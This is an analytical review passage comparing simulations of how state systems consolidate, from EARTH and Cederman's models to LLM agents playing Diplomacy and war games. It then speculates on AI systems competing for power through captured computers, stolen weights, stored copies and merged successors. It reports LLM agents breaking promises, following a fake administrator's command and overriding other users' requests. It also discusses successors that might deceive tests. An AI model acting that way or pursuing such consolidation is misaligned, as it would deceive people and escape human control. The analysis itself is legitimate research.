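Poulshock's *An Abstract Model of Historical Processes* (2017) leaves out territory. Each actor has an amount of power, and in every step it divides that power between keeping it, helping others and harming others. Help gives the recipient more power than the giver uses, as in trade, and harm destroys more power than the attacker uses. In Poulshock's numerical example, each unit used to help adds 1.2 units and each unit used to harm destroys 3. An actor dies when its power falls to zero.

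An attacker in this model gains none of the power it destroys, so conquest cannot snowball. It may still attack, because it cares about its relative position as well as its own power. Its satisfaction is

u = s^α / Σ(s²)

where s is its own power, the sum covers all actors including itself, and α lies between 2 and 3. Suppose two actors have 1 unit each. They could cooperate until both have 2, or the first could start a conflict that leaves it with 0.8 and its rival with 0.2. If α is 2.5, the first actor's satisfaction is 0.71 after cooperation and 0.84 after the conflict, so it prefers to ruin its rival. If α is 3, the figures are 1 and 0.75, and it prefers to cooperate.

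Whether rivals survive could therefore depend on a parameter that nobody has measured. Poulshock's model also makes sudden policy changes unlikely, which would slow the formation of a coalition against a new threat. But the article reports no simulation results and calls the model hypothetical, so it gives no evidence about how many actors would be left.

### Language models at the board

Much of the work with language models uses Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, players negotiate and then reveal their moves simultaneously. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which negotiated in ordinary language, and Diplodocus, which played a version without messages. WarAgent, first released in 2023, used language models to re-enact past conflicts, including both world wars, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of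 War* (2025).

The language-model agents in *Artificial Leviathan* (2024) also unite by agreement. Agents who rob one another start agreeing to obey others, until all of them answer directly or indirectly to one sovereign.

Cicero needed special training to play Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a program that lets ordinary language models play. Each model they tested played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model. As a player gained territory, it and the other players usually became more hostile to each other. This hostility is a first step towards balancing, but it does not show that the weaker players worked together effectively or stopped the leader.

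*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) set a version of Diplomacy in ancient China. Seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played the Warring States in 61 games. A state won by holding 14 of the map's 27 supply centres, which support armies, or by holding the most after 20 rounds. In the 11 games with ordinary instructions, the northern state of Yan won seven times. The 11 games lasted 19.6 rounds on average, so at most four ended before the 20-round limit.

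Weak states did disappear, and Han, the smallest, survived in only 16 of the 41 games in Chan's main comparison. But a state can win this game by leading at the end or by holding just over half the centres, which falls well short of universal empire.

In other studies, states cannot consolidate. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin 2026) ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini. In each period every agent either attacked or did nothing, and the first attack ended the game. War broke out in 65 per cent of games with two agents and 81 per cent with three.

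Chupilkin takes this as support for the view that multipolar systems are more prone to war, but part of the increase is expected simply because there is one more agent that could attack. If every agent had the same independent chance of attacking, adding a third would raise the figure from 65 to about 79 per cent. The models differed greatly in how often they attacked, which makes the expected increase smaller, so the third agent may also have changed how the others behaved.

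In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, each a nuclear crisis between two states. Every game had a winner, and 18 ended in a knockout, but there was no third state that could aid the loser.

### What the agents have already read

A language model that plays Qin or France was trained on text about the real country. If it forms an alliance against the strongest state, it may be reasoning about the game or repeating what historians and political scientists have written. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, acknowledges that its simulation recovers patterns in the training data about how countries are expected to behave, not their real political psychology.

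Chan's games clearly show a language model using knowledge from outside its instructions. A fault removed the text of an ancient Chinese oracle from the instructions and left only the chapter numbers, but the model supplied the chapters' names and meanings from its training data.

Yet Qin, which historically conquered all the other states, won only 7 of the 61 games, so the agents did not simply re-enact history. Their knowledge of it could still have affected play, for example by making them quicker to resist Qin. The instructions also drew on ancient texts and described Qin as good at attack but poor at keeping allies' trust. Hiding the names and shuffling the starting positions would help separate the effect of the map from the effect of the agents' historical knowledge.

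### Prompts, memory and short games

The wording of a model's instructions, or prompt, can change who wins. Duffy and colleagues found that their models often ordered armies to stay where they were. After they rewrote the prompt to demand attacks, Devstral-Small's record as France improved from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10. A researcher could therefore make a dominant power look rare or normal by changing only the prompt.

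Deadlines had a similar effect in Payne's crises. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one.

Chan changed only Han's instructions, adding readings from the oracle or from Tarot cards, and different states did best. With Tarot, Qin won five games out of ten. But all the games under one set of instructions formed a single campaign, in which every agent carried lessons from one game to the next. The ten games were therefore not independent, and the instructions may not explain the different winners. In a follow-up, how likely the state of Chu was to break into Qin's home territory depended on how many games the agents had already played, not on whether Han consulted the oracle.

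As in EARTH, time limits make it difficult to tell a lasting balance from an unfinished conquest. Duffy and colleagues stopped their games in the game year 1925. Chan's program also ended a game if no supply centre changed hands for three rounds. This happened in 11 of the 20 games where Han used the oracle only during play or only when reflecting afterwards. The states in those games may have deterred one another, or cautious agents may have stopped attacking for a while. Running the games for several hundred more rounds would show which.

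### Bargaining in words

Despite these problems, states played by language models can argue, invent a bargain or talk an ally out of a war, which states with fixed rules cannot. A rival could also bribe or deceive them, as Qin did to other states in Hui's account. In Chupilkin's two-agent games, letting the agents exchange messages cut the share of games that ended in war from 65 to 42.5 per cent, although nothing bound the agents to keep their word.

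Duffy and colleagues used another language model to judge whether four of the models playing Diplomacy kept their promises. The four players broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises on average. They broke promises to support another player's armies much more often than promises to stay neutral. A modeller could use such differences to study which commitments hold a coalition together.

Negotiation may restrain conquest too. OpenAI's o3 outscored its closest rival by 3.1 points when players could not communicate, but by only 0.65 when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations made o3 less likely to take land from its allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports a similar drop in the scores of an earlier model, o1, but that model seemed unable to handle the volume of messages. It also found that most models adapted to betrayal and new alliances less well than skilled human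 negotiators.

The agents also don't always respond to arguments as governments would. In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues had a model playing Turkey try to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. A fake administrator's command to obey shifted loyalties more than twice as far as the most successful of these methods. This is a weakness of language models, so it is little help in understanding diplomacy between human governments, though it could matter if AI systems became powers in their own right.

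Language models would be most informative inside an established simulation. A researcher could keep EARTH's map and its rules for the odds and losses of war, but have a language model choose each state's allies. Both versions would run until one state was left or the borders had stopped changing for a long time. Any difference in how many states survived would then come from that change, and repeating the test with several models and prompts would show how much the difference depended on the model or the prompt.

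## Whether easier attack leaves fewer states: fifty years of models compared

The simulations use different rules for the odds, losses and rewards of war. Scholars of international relations often group such differences under the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to take territory or resources compared with holding them. Many of them expect that when attack is easy, strong states will absorb weak ones until only a few large states remain. The simulations only partly support this, and Cederman's 1997 model contradicts it.

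### The claim and its critics

In the 1977 book *Offense and Defense in the International System*, George Quester linked easy attack to empire and argued that strong defences help states stay independent. A year later, Robert Jervis gave the theory its best-known form in an article on the security dilemma, the problem that arms a state buys for protection make its neighbours less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage or when states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. His claim concerned war and cooperation rather than how many states survive.

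Fearon (1997) observed in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that realists had come to rely heavily on the idea, possibly because polarity changes little over time. In the simulations, by contrast, modellers want to explain polarity.

In 1981 Robert Gilpin argued explicitly, in passages that Cederman quotes, that inventions favouring the offence encourage expansion and the consolidation of state systems by empires or great powers. His example is the Napoleonic way of war, which he credits with a continuous consolidation of western and eastern Europe. But France had the new methods before its enemies did, so the example does not show whether the consolidation came from easier attack or from France's head start. Gilpin also notes that such advantages have often been short-lived, but last longer when an innovation is large, complex and hard for other societies to adopt.

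Stuart Kaufman, who later co-edited the study of eight historical state systems, pointed out in *The Fragmentation and Consolidation of International Systems* (1997) that nationalism was threatening to split states from Canada to India while technology and markets were forcing closer economic integration. He saw that hardly anyone had tried to explain the effects of both at once. A theory that does so has to account for what holds states together as well as how easily they can conquer one another.

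Critics also doubt that anyone can measure the offense-defense balance. Jack Levy argued in 1984 that the concept was too vague to be useful in building theories. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) defends the theory that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, but he counts diplomacy, as well as weapons and geography, among the things that make conquest easy. On that definition, Cusack and Stoll's defenders and Cederman's alliances are part of the balance. Broadening the definition makes it harder to disprove the claim that the balance is important, because almost anything that stops a conqueror counts as an advantage for the defence.

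Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a two-state model to argue that a greater offensive advantage can sometimes lead to better outcomes. Because the model has only two states, it cannot show how many would survive in a larger system.

### Five settings under one name

A theorist can leave the balance vague, but a program needs numbers. Modellers have used at least five:

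- the superiority a state needs before it attacks;
- how surely the stronger side wins;
- what war costs;
- how much the winner keeps;
- how far from home a state can tax and fight.

One invention can change several of these at once. Nuclear missiles, for example, extend a state's reach across the world but also make war enormously destructive, and these two effects oppose each other.

The label can change even when the research question stays the same. In the 2001 draft on war sizes, in which technology lowers the attack threshold, Cederman attributed the spread of war to shifts in the offense-defense balance. In the published version, in which technology extends reach, Cederman wrote of "technological change" instead.

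### How surely the stronger side wins

Many of these models use some version of one formula for the odds of war. If the two sides have strengths A and B, the first wins with probability

p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

where m measures how decisive strength is. Dziubiński and colleagues call it γ. For 60 against 40, the stronger side wins 60 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 3 and 98 per cent if m is 10. If the winner takes all 100 units, the stronger side can expect to hold 60, 77 or 98 on average. It started with 60, so any m above 1 favours the strong and any m below 1 favours the weak.

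Gennaioli and Voth, in *State Capacity*, show how m could rise in practice. When money matters little in war, poor rulers have good odds against rich ones and often attack them. Rulers then have little reason to build an efficient tax system, since a neighbour may seize the revenue. When money matters a great deal, the richer side usually wins. Internally divided states, which find it hard to centralise, stop competing and gradually lose out to cohesive ones. War is frequent in both cases, so its frequency is an unreliable guide to how fast a system is consolidating.

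The calculation with 60 and 40 assumes that the winner takes everything. If the two states instead start with 60 and 40 provinces, m is 1, and each war transfers a single province, the stronger state has a 60 per cent chance of winning the first war. It tends to gain more provinces than it loses, and each gain improves its odds in the next war. If they fight until one of them has nothing left, the stronger state ends up with all 100 about 98 per cent of the time, which is about the same as its chance of winning a single war for everything when m is 10.

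In *A Life-Cycle Model of Human Social Groups Produces a U-Shaped Distribution*, the chance of victory also rises in proportion to a group's size. Some groups merge and then spread by outnumbering others in war. For hundreds of simulated years, small and very large groups are both common, with fewer in between. The model's creators consider a squared law more realistic for modern war. They expect it would produce this pattern faster and with more large groups, but they did not run that version.

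None of this is an advantage for attackers as such, because m treats both sides alike. To favour the defender, a modeller can multiply its strength by some number d:

p = A^m / (A^m + (dB)^m)

Here A is the attacker and B the defender. Cederman's 2001 rule for winning a round of battle is exactly this formula, with m = 10 and d = 2.2. Keeping d at 2.2 and changing m gives the attacker these chances:

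| Attacker against defender | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 against 40 | 41% | 24% | 2% |
| 75 against 25 | 58% | 72% | 96% |

When strength is decisive, a strong defence makes states of nearly equal strength almost safe from each other but does very little for a state with a third of its rival's strength. It can therefore preserve a system of similarly strong states yet fail to stop an empire that is already much stronger than its neighbours.

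### What each model changes

| Model | Change | Effect on the number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Cusack and Stoll (EARTH) | War costs more | Several states survive more often |
| Cusack and Stoll (EARTH) | Winners receive larger reparations | Inconsistent |
| Cederman, 1997 | Defenders have a greater advantage | A single great power becomes more likely |
| Cederman, 2001, from the start | Attack requires greater superiority | Fewer states |
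| Cederman, 2001, settled world | Attack and victory require less superiority | Fewer states, from 66 to 6 in one run |
| Dziubiński and colleagues | Strength becomes more decisive | One state if m is above 1; several can survive if it is below 1 |
| Dziubiński and colleagues | War destroys more | No change at first, then several states can survive |
| Chiefdom model (*Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*) | Strength becomes more decisive | Occasional unions of all villages, which later break up |
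| Turchin and colleagues | High ground gives no protection | Not measured; large states arise in less realistic places |
| Bennett, 2022 | Military supply improves equally for all | Fairly large, evenly matched states |
| Bennett, 2022 | Supply improves first near the nomads | Some very large states, which later collapse |
| Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues | No mountains or other obstacles | Europe unites too, a few centuries after China |
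| McDonald and Galambos | War costs more | Fewer wars and fewer unions under threat |

Fewer states generally remain when strength is more decisive and terrain is easier, and more remain when war brings greater losses. But either raising or lowering the superiority needed for an attack can reduce the number of states.

The effects of reach are less certain than they look. Axelrod found that one actor tended to dominate when all ten could reach one another, but Minta Gómez found no lasting leader among 100. In Cederman's 2001 model, reach seems to matter at least as much as the attack threshold. Preliminary experiments suggested that the loss of strength over distance is very important in slowing conquest. Cederman also had to keep income from remote provinces at about a fifth of the full rate, because a much higher rate would have made conquest too easy and started war across the whole map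 at once.

### Why costly war and strong defences have different effects

Costly war and strong defences both make conquest harder, but costly war preserved many states in EARTH, while strong defences could produce a single great power in Cederman's 1997 model. The results likely differ because costly war and strong defences restrain different states.

Suppose that every war destroys a tenth of each side's power. A state with a power of 50 then loses 5 by conquering a neighbour worth 3, so the war isn't worth fighting even if victory is certain. A state with a power of 5 loses only 0.5 for a chance at the same gain. The losses therefore hold back the state that is closest to empire. Now suppose instead that war destroys no power, but an attacker must be 2.2 times as strong as its target. The large state easily meets this condition, but the small one is only 1.7 times as strong as the neighbour,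 so this rule holds back the large state's potential rivals.

This explanation holds only if losses grow with the attacker's size. A fixed loss of 2 units per war would barely affect the large state but would ruin the small one, so it would work more like Cederman's rule.

It also matters who bears the losses, because a very destructive war can still reward conquest if most of the dead are the loser's. In Bennett's 2022 model, the winner loses 10 per cent of the warriors it sends and the loser 80 per cent, and the loser's remaining warriors in the conquered region join the winner. If 120 warriors defeat a one-region state with 100, then 92 of the 220 die, but the winner ends up with 128.

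Cederman's 2001 program leaves out battle losses, so it has no equivalent of the setting that preserved states in EARTH. Adding proportional losses to Cederman's model and a superiority rule to EARTH would show whether this difference is enough to explain the contradiction. Several other differences between the models could also contribute.

**Starting conditions.** The number of states at the start cannot explain much, because both models begin with many small ones, 98 in EARTH and 400 in Cederman's 1997 model. The number of potential conquerors may matter more. In EARTH's runs without defenders, any state may attack, while in the 1997 model only the predators do. A strong defence is more likely to leave a single conqueror if there were few to begin with. The 2001 version also distributes resources unevenly at the start, giving 10 units to a random 5 per cent of the 900 states and none to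 the rest. Cusack and Stoll varied initial inequality and found no consistent effect, but they did not combine it with an advantage for defenders.

Costly war might only delay empire past EARTH's iteration limit. Suppose that 40 per cent of systems last to the limit when war is cheap, and that costly war halves the risk of collapse in each iteration. About 63 per cent would then last to the limit, although all would eventually collapse. Doubling the limit would bring the figure back to 40 per cent. If the figure instead stayed near 63 per cent, costly war would have produced a real balance. The systems that endured in EARTH kept most of their states on average, which suggests that delay isn't the whole explanation.

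Rivals of equal size probably explain most of the reversal within Cederman's own work, where a strong defence does harm before large states exist but protects them once they have formed.

Uneven growth can overcome any fixed defence. Suppose a state must be 2.2 times as strong as its neighbour to attack. If it starts 1.5 times as strong and grows 1 per cent a year faster, it reaches that ratio after about 38 years. Raising the required ratio to 3 delays the attack until year 70 but does not prevent it, unless the neighbour catches up or finds allies in the meantime. This fits the harm that unequal growth did in EARTH. It doesn't explain why strong defences did harm in the 1997 model, where states could also pull ahead by conquering.

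### Is the offense-defense balance decisive?

The models do not show that the offense-defense balance is the decisive parameter. Some of its components have large effects, but they can work against one another, and the effect of the superiority rule depends on whether large rivals already exist. Differences in growth and the rate of break-up affect the long-run number of states at least as much.

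Bennett's experiments with shared and uneven improvements in military supply give the best evidence on growth, although they do not perfectly isolate the effect of timing. They suggest that a new weapon's effect depends on who gets it first and how long that lead lasts, as well as on whether the weapon favours attack.

A period of easy attack may also end. Cederman's 2001 model lowers the threshold permanently once a state adopts the new technology, but Cederman expects real states to respond with defensive technology that would make attack harder again.

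The number of states would then recover only if states also break up. In the first section's example, absorption and break-up balanced at 10 states. If easier attack doubles the risk of absorption for ten years, the number of states falls to about 5.7. Ten years after the risk returns to normal, the number is back up to about 8.4. If the risk doubled permanently, the number would settle at 5, or at 10 if the rate of break-up doubled too.

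A model in which states cannot break up, such as Cederman's 2001 version, can exaggerate the importance of the offense-defense balance because conquered provinces can never undo the conquest by seceding.

Conquest and break-up may not be independent either. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, model factions that either accept the political order or start a costly rebellion. A little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can suddenly bring down the state once political inequality has built up. Their model predicts that a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful and best able to wage war abroad. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data and tested the model by varying its assumptions, so the prediction is tentative. If it is right, the power that helps a state conquer others also makes it more likely to collapse, and a simulation that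 changes only the ease of attack will overstate how long the resulting empires last.

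## Which assumptions fail when the actors are AI systems

The models compared above differ on alliances, terrain and the ease of attack, but most share a set of assumptions about the actors, each of which could fail for AI systems. In these models, a state occupies one place and disappears when it loses that place. It gains a limited amount from each conquest, stays separate until another state conquers it, deals mainly with its neighbours and acts at about the same pace as the others.

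In this section, an AI system is a trained model together with the computers that run it. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run many copies at once. The rivals might be AI systems with goals of their own, or companies and governments that depend on such systems. None of the simulations described so far has actors like these, since even the language models in Diplomacy played ordinary countries. The claims below about rivalry between AI systems are therefore conjecture, except where experiments or measurements of current AI bear on them. The numerical examples are invented.

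### One actor in one place

A state in EARTH follows a single decision rule no matter how many hexagons it holds. A thousand copies of an AI model count as one actor only if they act together. They start out identical, but each gets its own instructions, handles different information and may serve a different user.

If the copies of a large AI system stay united, the system has no provinces with interests of their own, so it rarely breaks up and consolidation is harder to reverse. If the copies drift apart, any of them could become a new actor. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of turning against the rest in any month, at least one will do so in about 63 per cent of months, though a single copy that does so matters only if it controls computers that the others cannot switch off.

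Experiments suggest that current AI agents do not automatically work well together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams on two software projects and ten consulting proposals. Agents in teams checked less often for system-wide safety failures, and more often ignored them or treated them as someone else's responsibility. Letting agents criticise one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help, but appointing one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification did. More capable models were not consistently better. Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed the largest gap between team and single agent on one task and the smallest on another.

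Conflicting loyalties add to the difficulty. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) used four settings in which simulated users shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew.

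METR, which evaluates AI models, has also investigated how agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

None of this measures whether copies would stay loyal to one another in a contest for power. The nearest evidence comes from Chan's games, which suggest that shared weights are not enough to make copies allies. Seven copies of one model played seven rival states and took one another's territory because their instructions put them on different sides.

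A group of copies might be one actor even if its members disagree. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman 2026), the philosopher Christian List discusses group agency, the idea that a corporation or nation-state is best understood as an agent with its own goals, and whether it applies to swarms of AI agents. A researcher could use Axelrod's three tests for a new political actor to measure whether copies of a model count as one actor. The researcher would give the copies conflicting local interests, then record how often the copies defy a common leader, whether they protect one another, and whether outsiders negotiate with them as a unit.

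### Survival as a stored file

In the fair-odds illustration, a conquered state never returns, so the model always ends with one owner. But an AI system that loses its last computer can survive as a copy of its weights on a disk, and someone can run it again later.

Suppose there are ten systems. Each active one has a 0.1 yearly rate of losing all its computers, and each inactive one has a 0.05 yearly rate of being restored. The average number active settles at

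10 × 0.05/(0.05 + 0.1) ≈ 3.3

instead of falling steadily. Universal empire is then no longer an absorbing state, because the process can leave it.

However, a restored system may have very little power. If the winner holds 99 per cent of the world's computers and the restored system holds 1 per cent, the effective number of actors is only 1.02. The saved file also becomes outdated. If active systems double in capability every year, a system restored after three years faces rivals eight times as capable as those it left.

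Open-weight models give some idea of how strong such survivors might be, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and can't recall copies that thousands of people already have. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best of these models score about as well on cybersecurity as the leading closed models did six or seven months earlier. That delay is short by the standards of states, but it could be long if AI progress speeds up.

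A winner would also have a reason to find and destroy stored copies, and to monitor who buys enough computers to run one. Permanently eliminating the loser then depends more on surveillance after the war than on winning it.

### What conquest and theft bring in

In most of the models, a conqueror gains only part of the value of what it captures, for example because remote provinces yield little income. Captured computers could be worth much more to an AI system, because it can load its own weights onto them and run extra copies of itself almost at once.

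Suppose an AI system with 50 units of computing power captures 10 more units five times. Its strength rises to 60 if the captured machines contribute a fifth of their capacity, and to 100 if they contribute all of it. Full use of captured computers therefore makes further conquest easier and pushes towards consolidation.

A defender can reduce what an attacker gains by disabling its machines before it loses them. The situation would then resemble the case in *The Strategy of Conquest* where war is so destructive that nobody profits from fighting, and several kingdoms survive. This deters an attacker only if it expects the machines to be useless, and a defender that hopes to recover them may hesitate to wreck them.

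Stealing an AI system's weights differs from conquest because the owner keeps the original. Total strength can therefore rise, whereas it is fixed in Wagner's game. If a system's strength is the number of its computers multiplied by the quality of its software, a leader with 50 computers and quality 4 has a strength of 200, and a rival with 50 computers and quality 1 has a strength of 50. The effective number of actors is about 1.5. If the rival steals the leader's weights, both have a strength of 200 and the effective number rises to 2.

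Stealing software cannot make up for a shortage of hardware. If the leader has 80 computers and the rival has 20, the theft still leaves the leader four times as strong as the rival, down from 16 times. Copying software therefore tends to preserve several rivals only where computers are fairly evenly divided among them.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay, considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. A central question is how easily rivals can copy the leader. The essay points out that the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a single graph of performance, made similar systems easier to reproduce. A company that sells access to its AI also lets customers train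 their own models on what it generates.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* predicts that copying a leading AI developer's technology will become much harder. The commenter argues that once AIs have replaced the developer's human staff, no employees can leak secrets and no spy can get hired, and that a developer that is further ahead should be better at stopping cyberattacks. The commenter concludes that even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This assumes that the developer can keep its own AIs from leaking secrets, which depends on whether copies of an AI stay loyal.

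### Merging by agreement

States in EARTH and Geosim remain separate until one conquers another. McDonald and Galambos let states unite voluntarily, but the weaker partner gives up control of policy and pays higher taxes. AI systems might be able to offer each other better terms.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can be a universal empire or a democratic world republic with many independent groups inside it. A singleton can also arise without conquest, for instance if all advanced cultures come to hold the same values, or if a moral code spreads that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents follow such a code, the others gain by joining, provided somebody can monitor and enforce compliance.

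Proposals for merged goals would produce a similar result by design. Two systems would hand their resources to a jointly built successor that pursues a weighted sum of their goals. Suppose the successor must choose one of three projects. The first is worth 10 to one system and nothing to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is a compromise worth 7 to each. With equal weights, the projects score 5, 5 and 7, so the successor chooses the compromise. Each system gets 7, compared with an average of 5 if they tossed a coin over whose project to carry out.

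The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and its members all maximise expected utility using the same probabilities, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. The theorem does not determine the weights, so two rival systems would have to bargain over them, presumably taking into account what each could gain by fighting.

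Suppose two AI systems hold 60 and 40 units, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of the total. If their odds of winning are proportional to their holdings, they can expect to keep 48 and 32 units. A shared successor that devotes 60 units to the first system's goal and 40 to the second's is better for both. Any other division of the 100 units that gives the first system's goal between 48 and 68 is also better for both.

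The same reasoning removes an obstacle to union in McDonald and Galambos's model. If both sides pay the same tax and the union serves their goals equally, then under the model's formula union is worth exactly as much to the candidate as peaceful independence. Even a slight outside threat would then be enough to make the candidate join.

#### Why a merger is hard to verify

The second system has to give up its 40 units before it can be sure what the successor will do with them. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that the successor will secretly serve only the first system's goal. Its expected benefit from merging is then 40(1 − q), which exceeds the 32 it expects from war only if q is below 0.2. If it thought the chance of fraud was one in four, it would therefore refuse a merger that benefits both sides.

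Several checks are possible, but each leaves a way to cheat:

- The partners could inspect the successor's weights. A goal does not appear there as a readable instruction, though, and researchers can so far interpret only parts of what a model's weights do.
- They could test its behaviour, but it might recognise the test or change once it controls the resources.
- They could train it together from the beginning, with both watching the data and the code. Each would still have to trust the computers on which the training runs.
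- They could hand over resources in stages, which limits the loss from an early betrayal but not from one after most of the resources have changed hands.

Even if the successor is perfectly honest, either partner could keep a copy of its old self and some hidden computers, then return as a rival after the merger. Proving that no such copy exists anywhere is harder than proving what one particular program does.

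Forethought suggests that countries might use AI to make credible commitments never to split their bloc, but it does not describe a mechanism. The language models in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games often broke their promises, so there is no reason to trust present models on their word alone.

#### What reliable agreements would do

Verification that worked would not necessarily protect weak AI systems. Two systems that could bind themselves to an agreement could safely divide a third between them, as Wagner feared states might do. Reliable commitments would also help the victim's defenders, because none of them could promise help and then stay out, so the effect depends on which bargain is made first.

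A merger made for defence can upset the balance. Suppose one system has 40 per cent of the world's power and six others have 10 per cent each. If the six form an ordinary alliance, they can resist the leader, but each has some reason to fear what its partners would do after a victory. If they merge, the merged system has 60 per cent. Under Wagner's rules it can absorb the former leader without risk, and the number of actors falls from seven to two and then to one.

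A merged system might also last longer than a conquered empire. In Turchin's 2013 model, a universal empire gradually loses the institutions that hold it together, but a digital system could compare each copy with the original file and replace any that had changed. Bostrom argues that surveillance and other security technology might make a singleton permanently stable. Comparing files would not catch the failures in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, however, because they came from how the agents divided responsibility.

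### A world where everyone is a neighbour

In most of the simulations, borders, distance or terrain limit whom a state can fight. A cyberattack can reach any computer on a connected network, so in a cyber conflict every AI system in effect borders every other.

An attacker that picks its weakest neighbour, as in EARTH, then has far more targets to choose from. In the earlier example with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 10, the weakest of 97 neighbours would average about 0.1, compared with 1.4 for the weakest of six. Errors in estimating power also become more dangerous. In the example where every neighbour has an actual power of 10, the weakest-looking of 97 would seem to have about 7.5, compared with 8.7 for six.

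Unlimited reach also helps victims, since a system under attack can ask any other system for help instead of only those nearby. Axelrod's and Minta Gómez's experiments had opposite results on whether unlimited reach favours empire, so that question remains unsettled.

Distance stops mattering only for software, which still depends on data centres, chip factories and electricity. An attacker that breaks into a data centre over a network may be able to steal from it or run programs there, but the people on site can still disconnect the power. To hold the machines for long, the attacker needs physical control of them or the cooperation of whoever has it.

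Rivals also depend on one another for chips. Forethought notes that companies in many countries carry out essential steps in making semiconductors, and that no country could make them alone without a large short-term loss of output. Forethought also expects most manufacturing to stay outside the United States even if American companies lead in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. For example, an American AI system might instruct workers in a German factory, but the robots they build would still be in Germany.

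A suitable simulation would therefore need one map on which every system could steal from or sabotage every other, and a second on which only nearby forces could seize chips and power stations. A system might dominate one map and remain weak on the other, so several powers could survive if none led on both.

### Whether defence catches up with attack

AI could also increase the effort that both sides put into attack and defence. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws. In these models, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and suggest that it may help to explain the effects of AI that scales up existing capabilities.

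The reversal can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender both search for them. Each has the same probability of finding any given flaw, independently of the other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so an attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that an attack succeeds |
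|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 39% |
| 99% | 9% |

When both sides search a little for flaws, the attacker usually finds none. When both search moderately, the attacker is very likely to find one that the defender overlooked. When both search almost exhaustively, hardly any flaws are left.

The defender benefits from the last stage only if it keeps up with the attacker in finding flaws. If the attacker finds each flaw with a probability of 99 per cent but the defender still does so with a probability of 50 per cent, the attack succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. The program in the example also never changes, whereas real developers keep adding code that may contain new flaws. In addition, some users are slow to install repairs.

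The number of AI systems that survive depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage first. If attackers do, they may eliminate weak systems before strong defences develop, and those defences would then protect the few that remain. The number would recover only if systems split or were restored from stored copies. In Cederman's 1997 model, however, easy attack at an early stage can let several large rivals grow.

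Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues from the historical record that new technology seldom moves the balance between offense and defense much. In reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that the number of deaths in conflict does not measure the balance. The objection is sound for consolidation, because a conqueror can absorb a state with few deaths, as when the target surrenders, and two evenly matched states can kill millions without moving a border.

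### Unequal growth

Unequal growth made universal empire more likely in the EARTH simulation, even though the differences in growth were small. With AI, those differences might be large and self-reinforcing, so one actor could become dominant without conquering anyone.

Ordinary exponential growth preserves relative size if everyone grows at the same rate. Forethought considers what happens if growth instead speeds up as an economy gets larger, which could follow once AI and robots do nearly all work and an economy can use its output to build more workers. The essay illustrates this with

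Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k sets the pace. Let two economies start at 60 and 40, with k = 1/1,800 and time in years. After 15 years they have reached 120 and 60, so the leader's share has risen from 60 to 67 per cent. After 27 years they are at 600 and 100, and the share is 86 per cent. After 29 years it is 94 per cent. The formula gives the leader infinite output after 30 years, so it can only describe a period before physical limits take effect.

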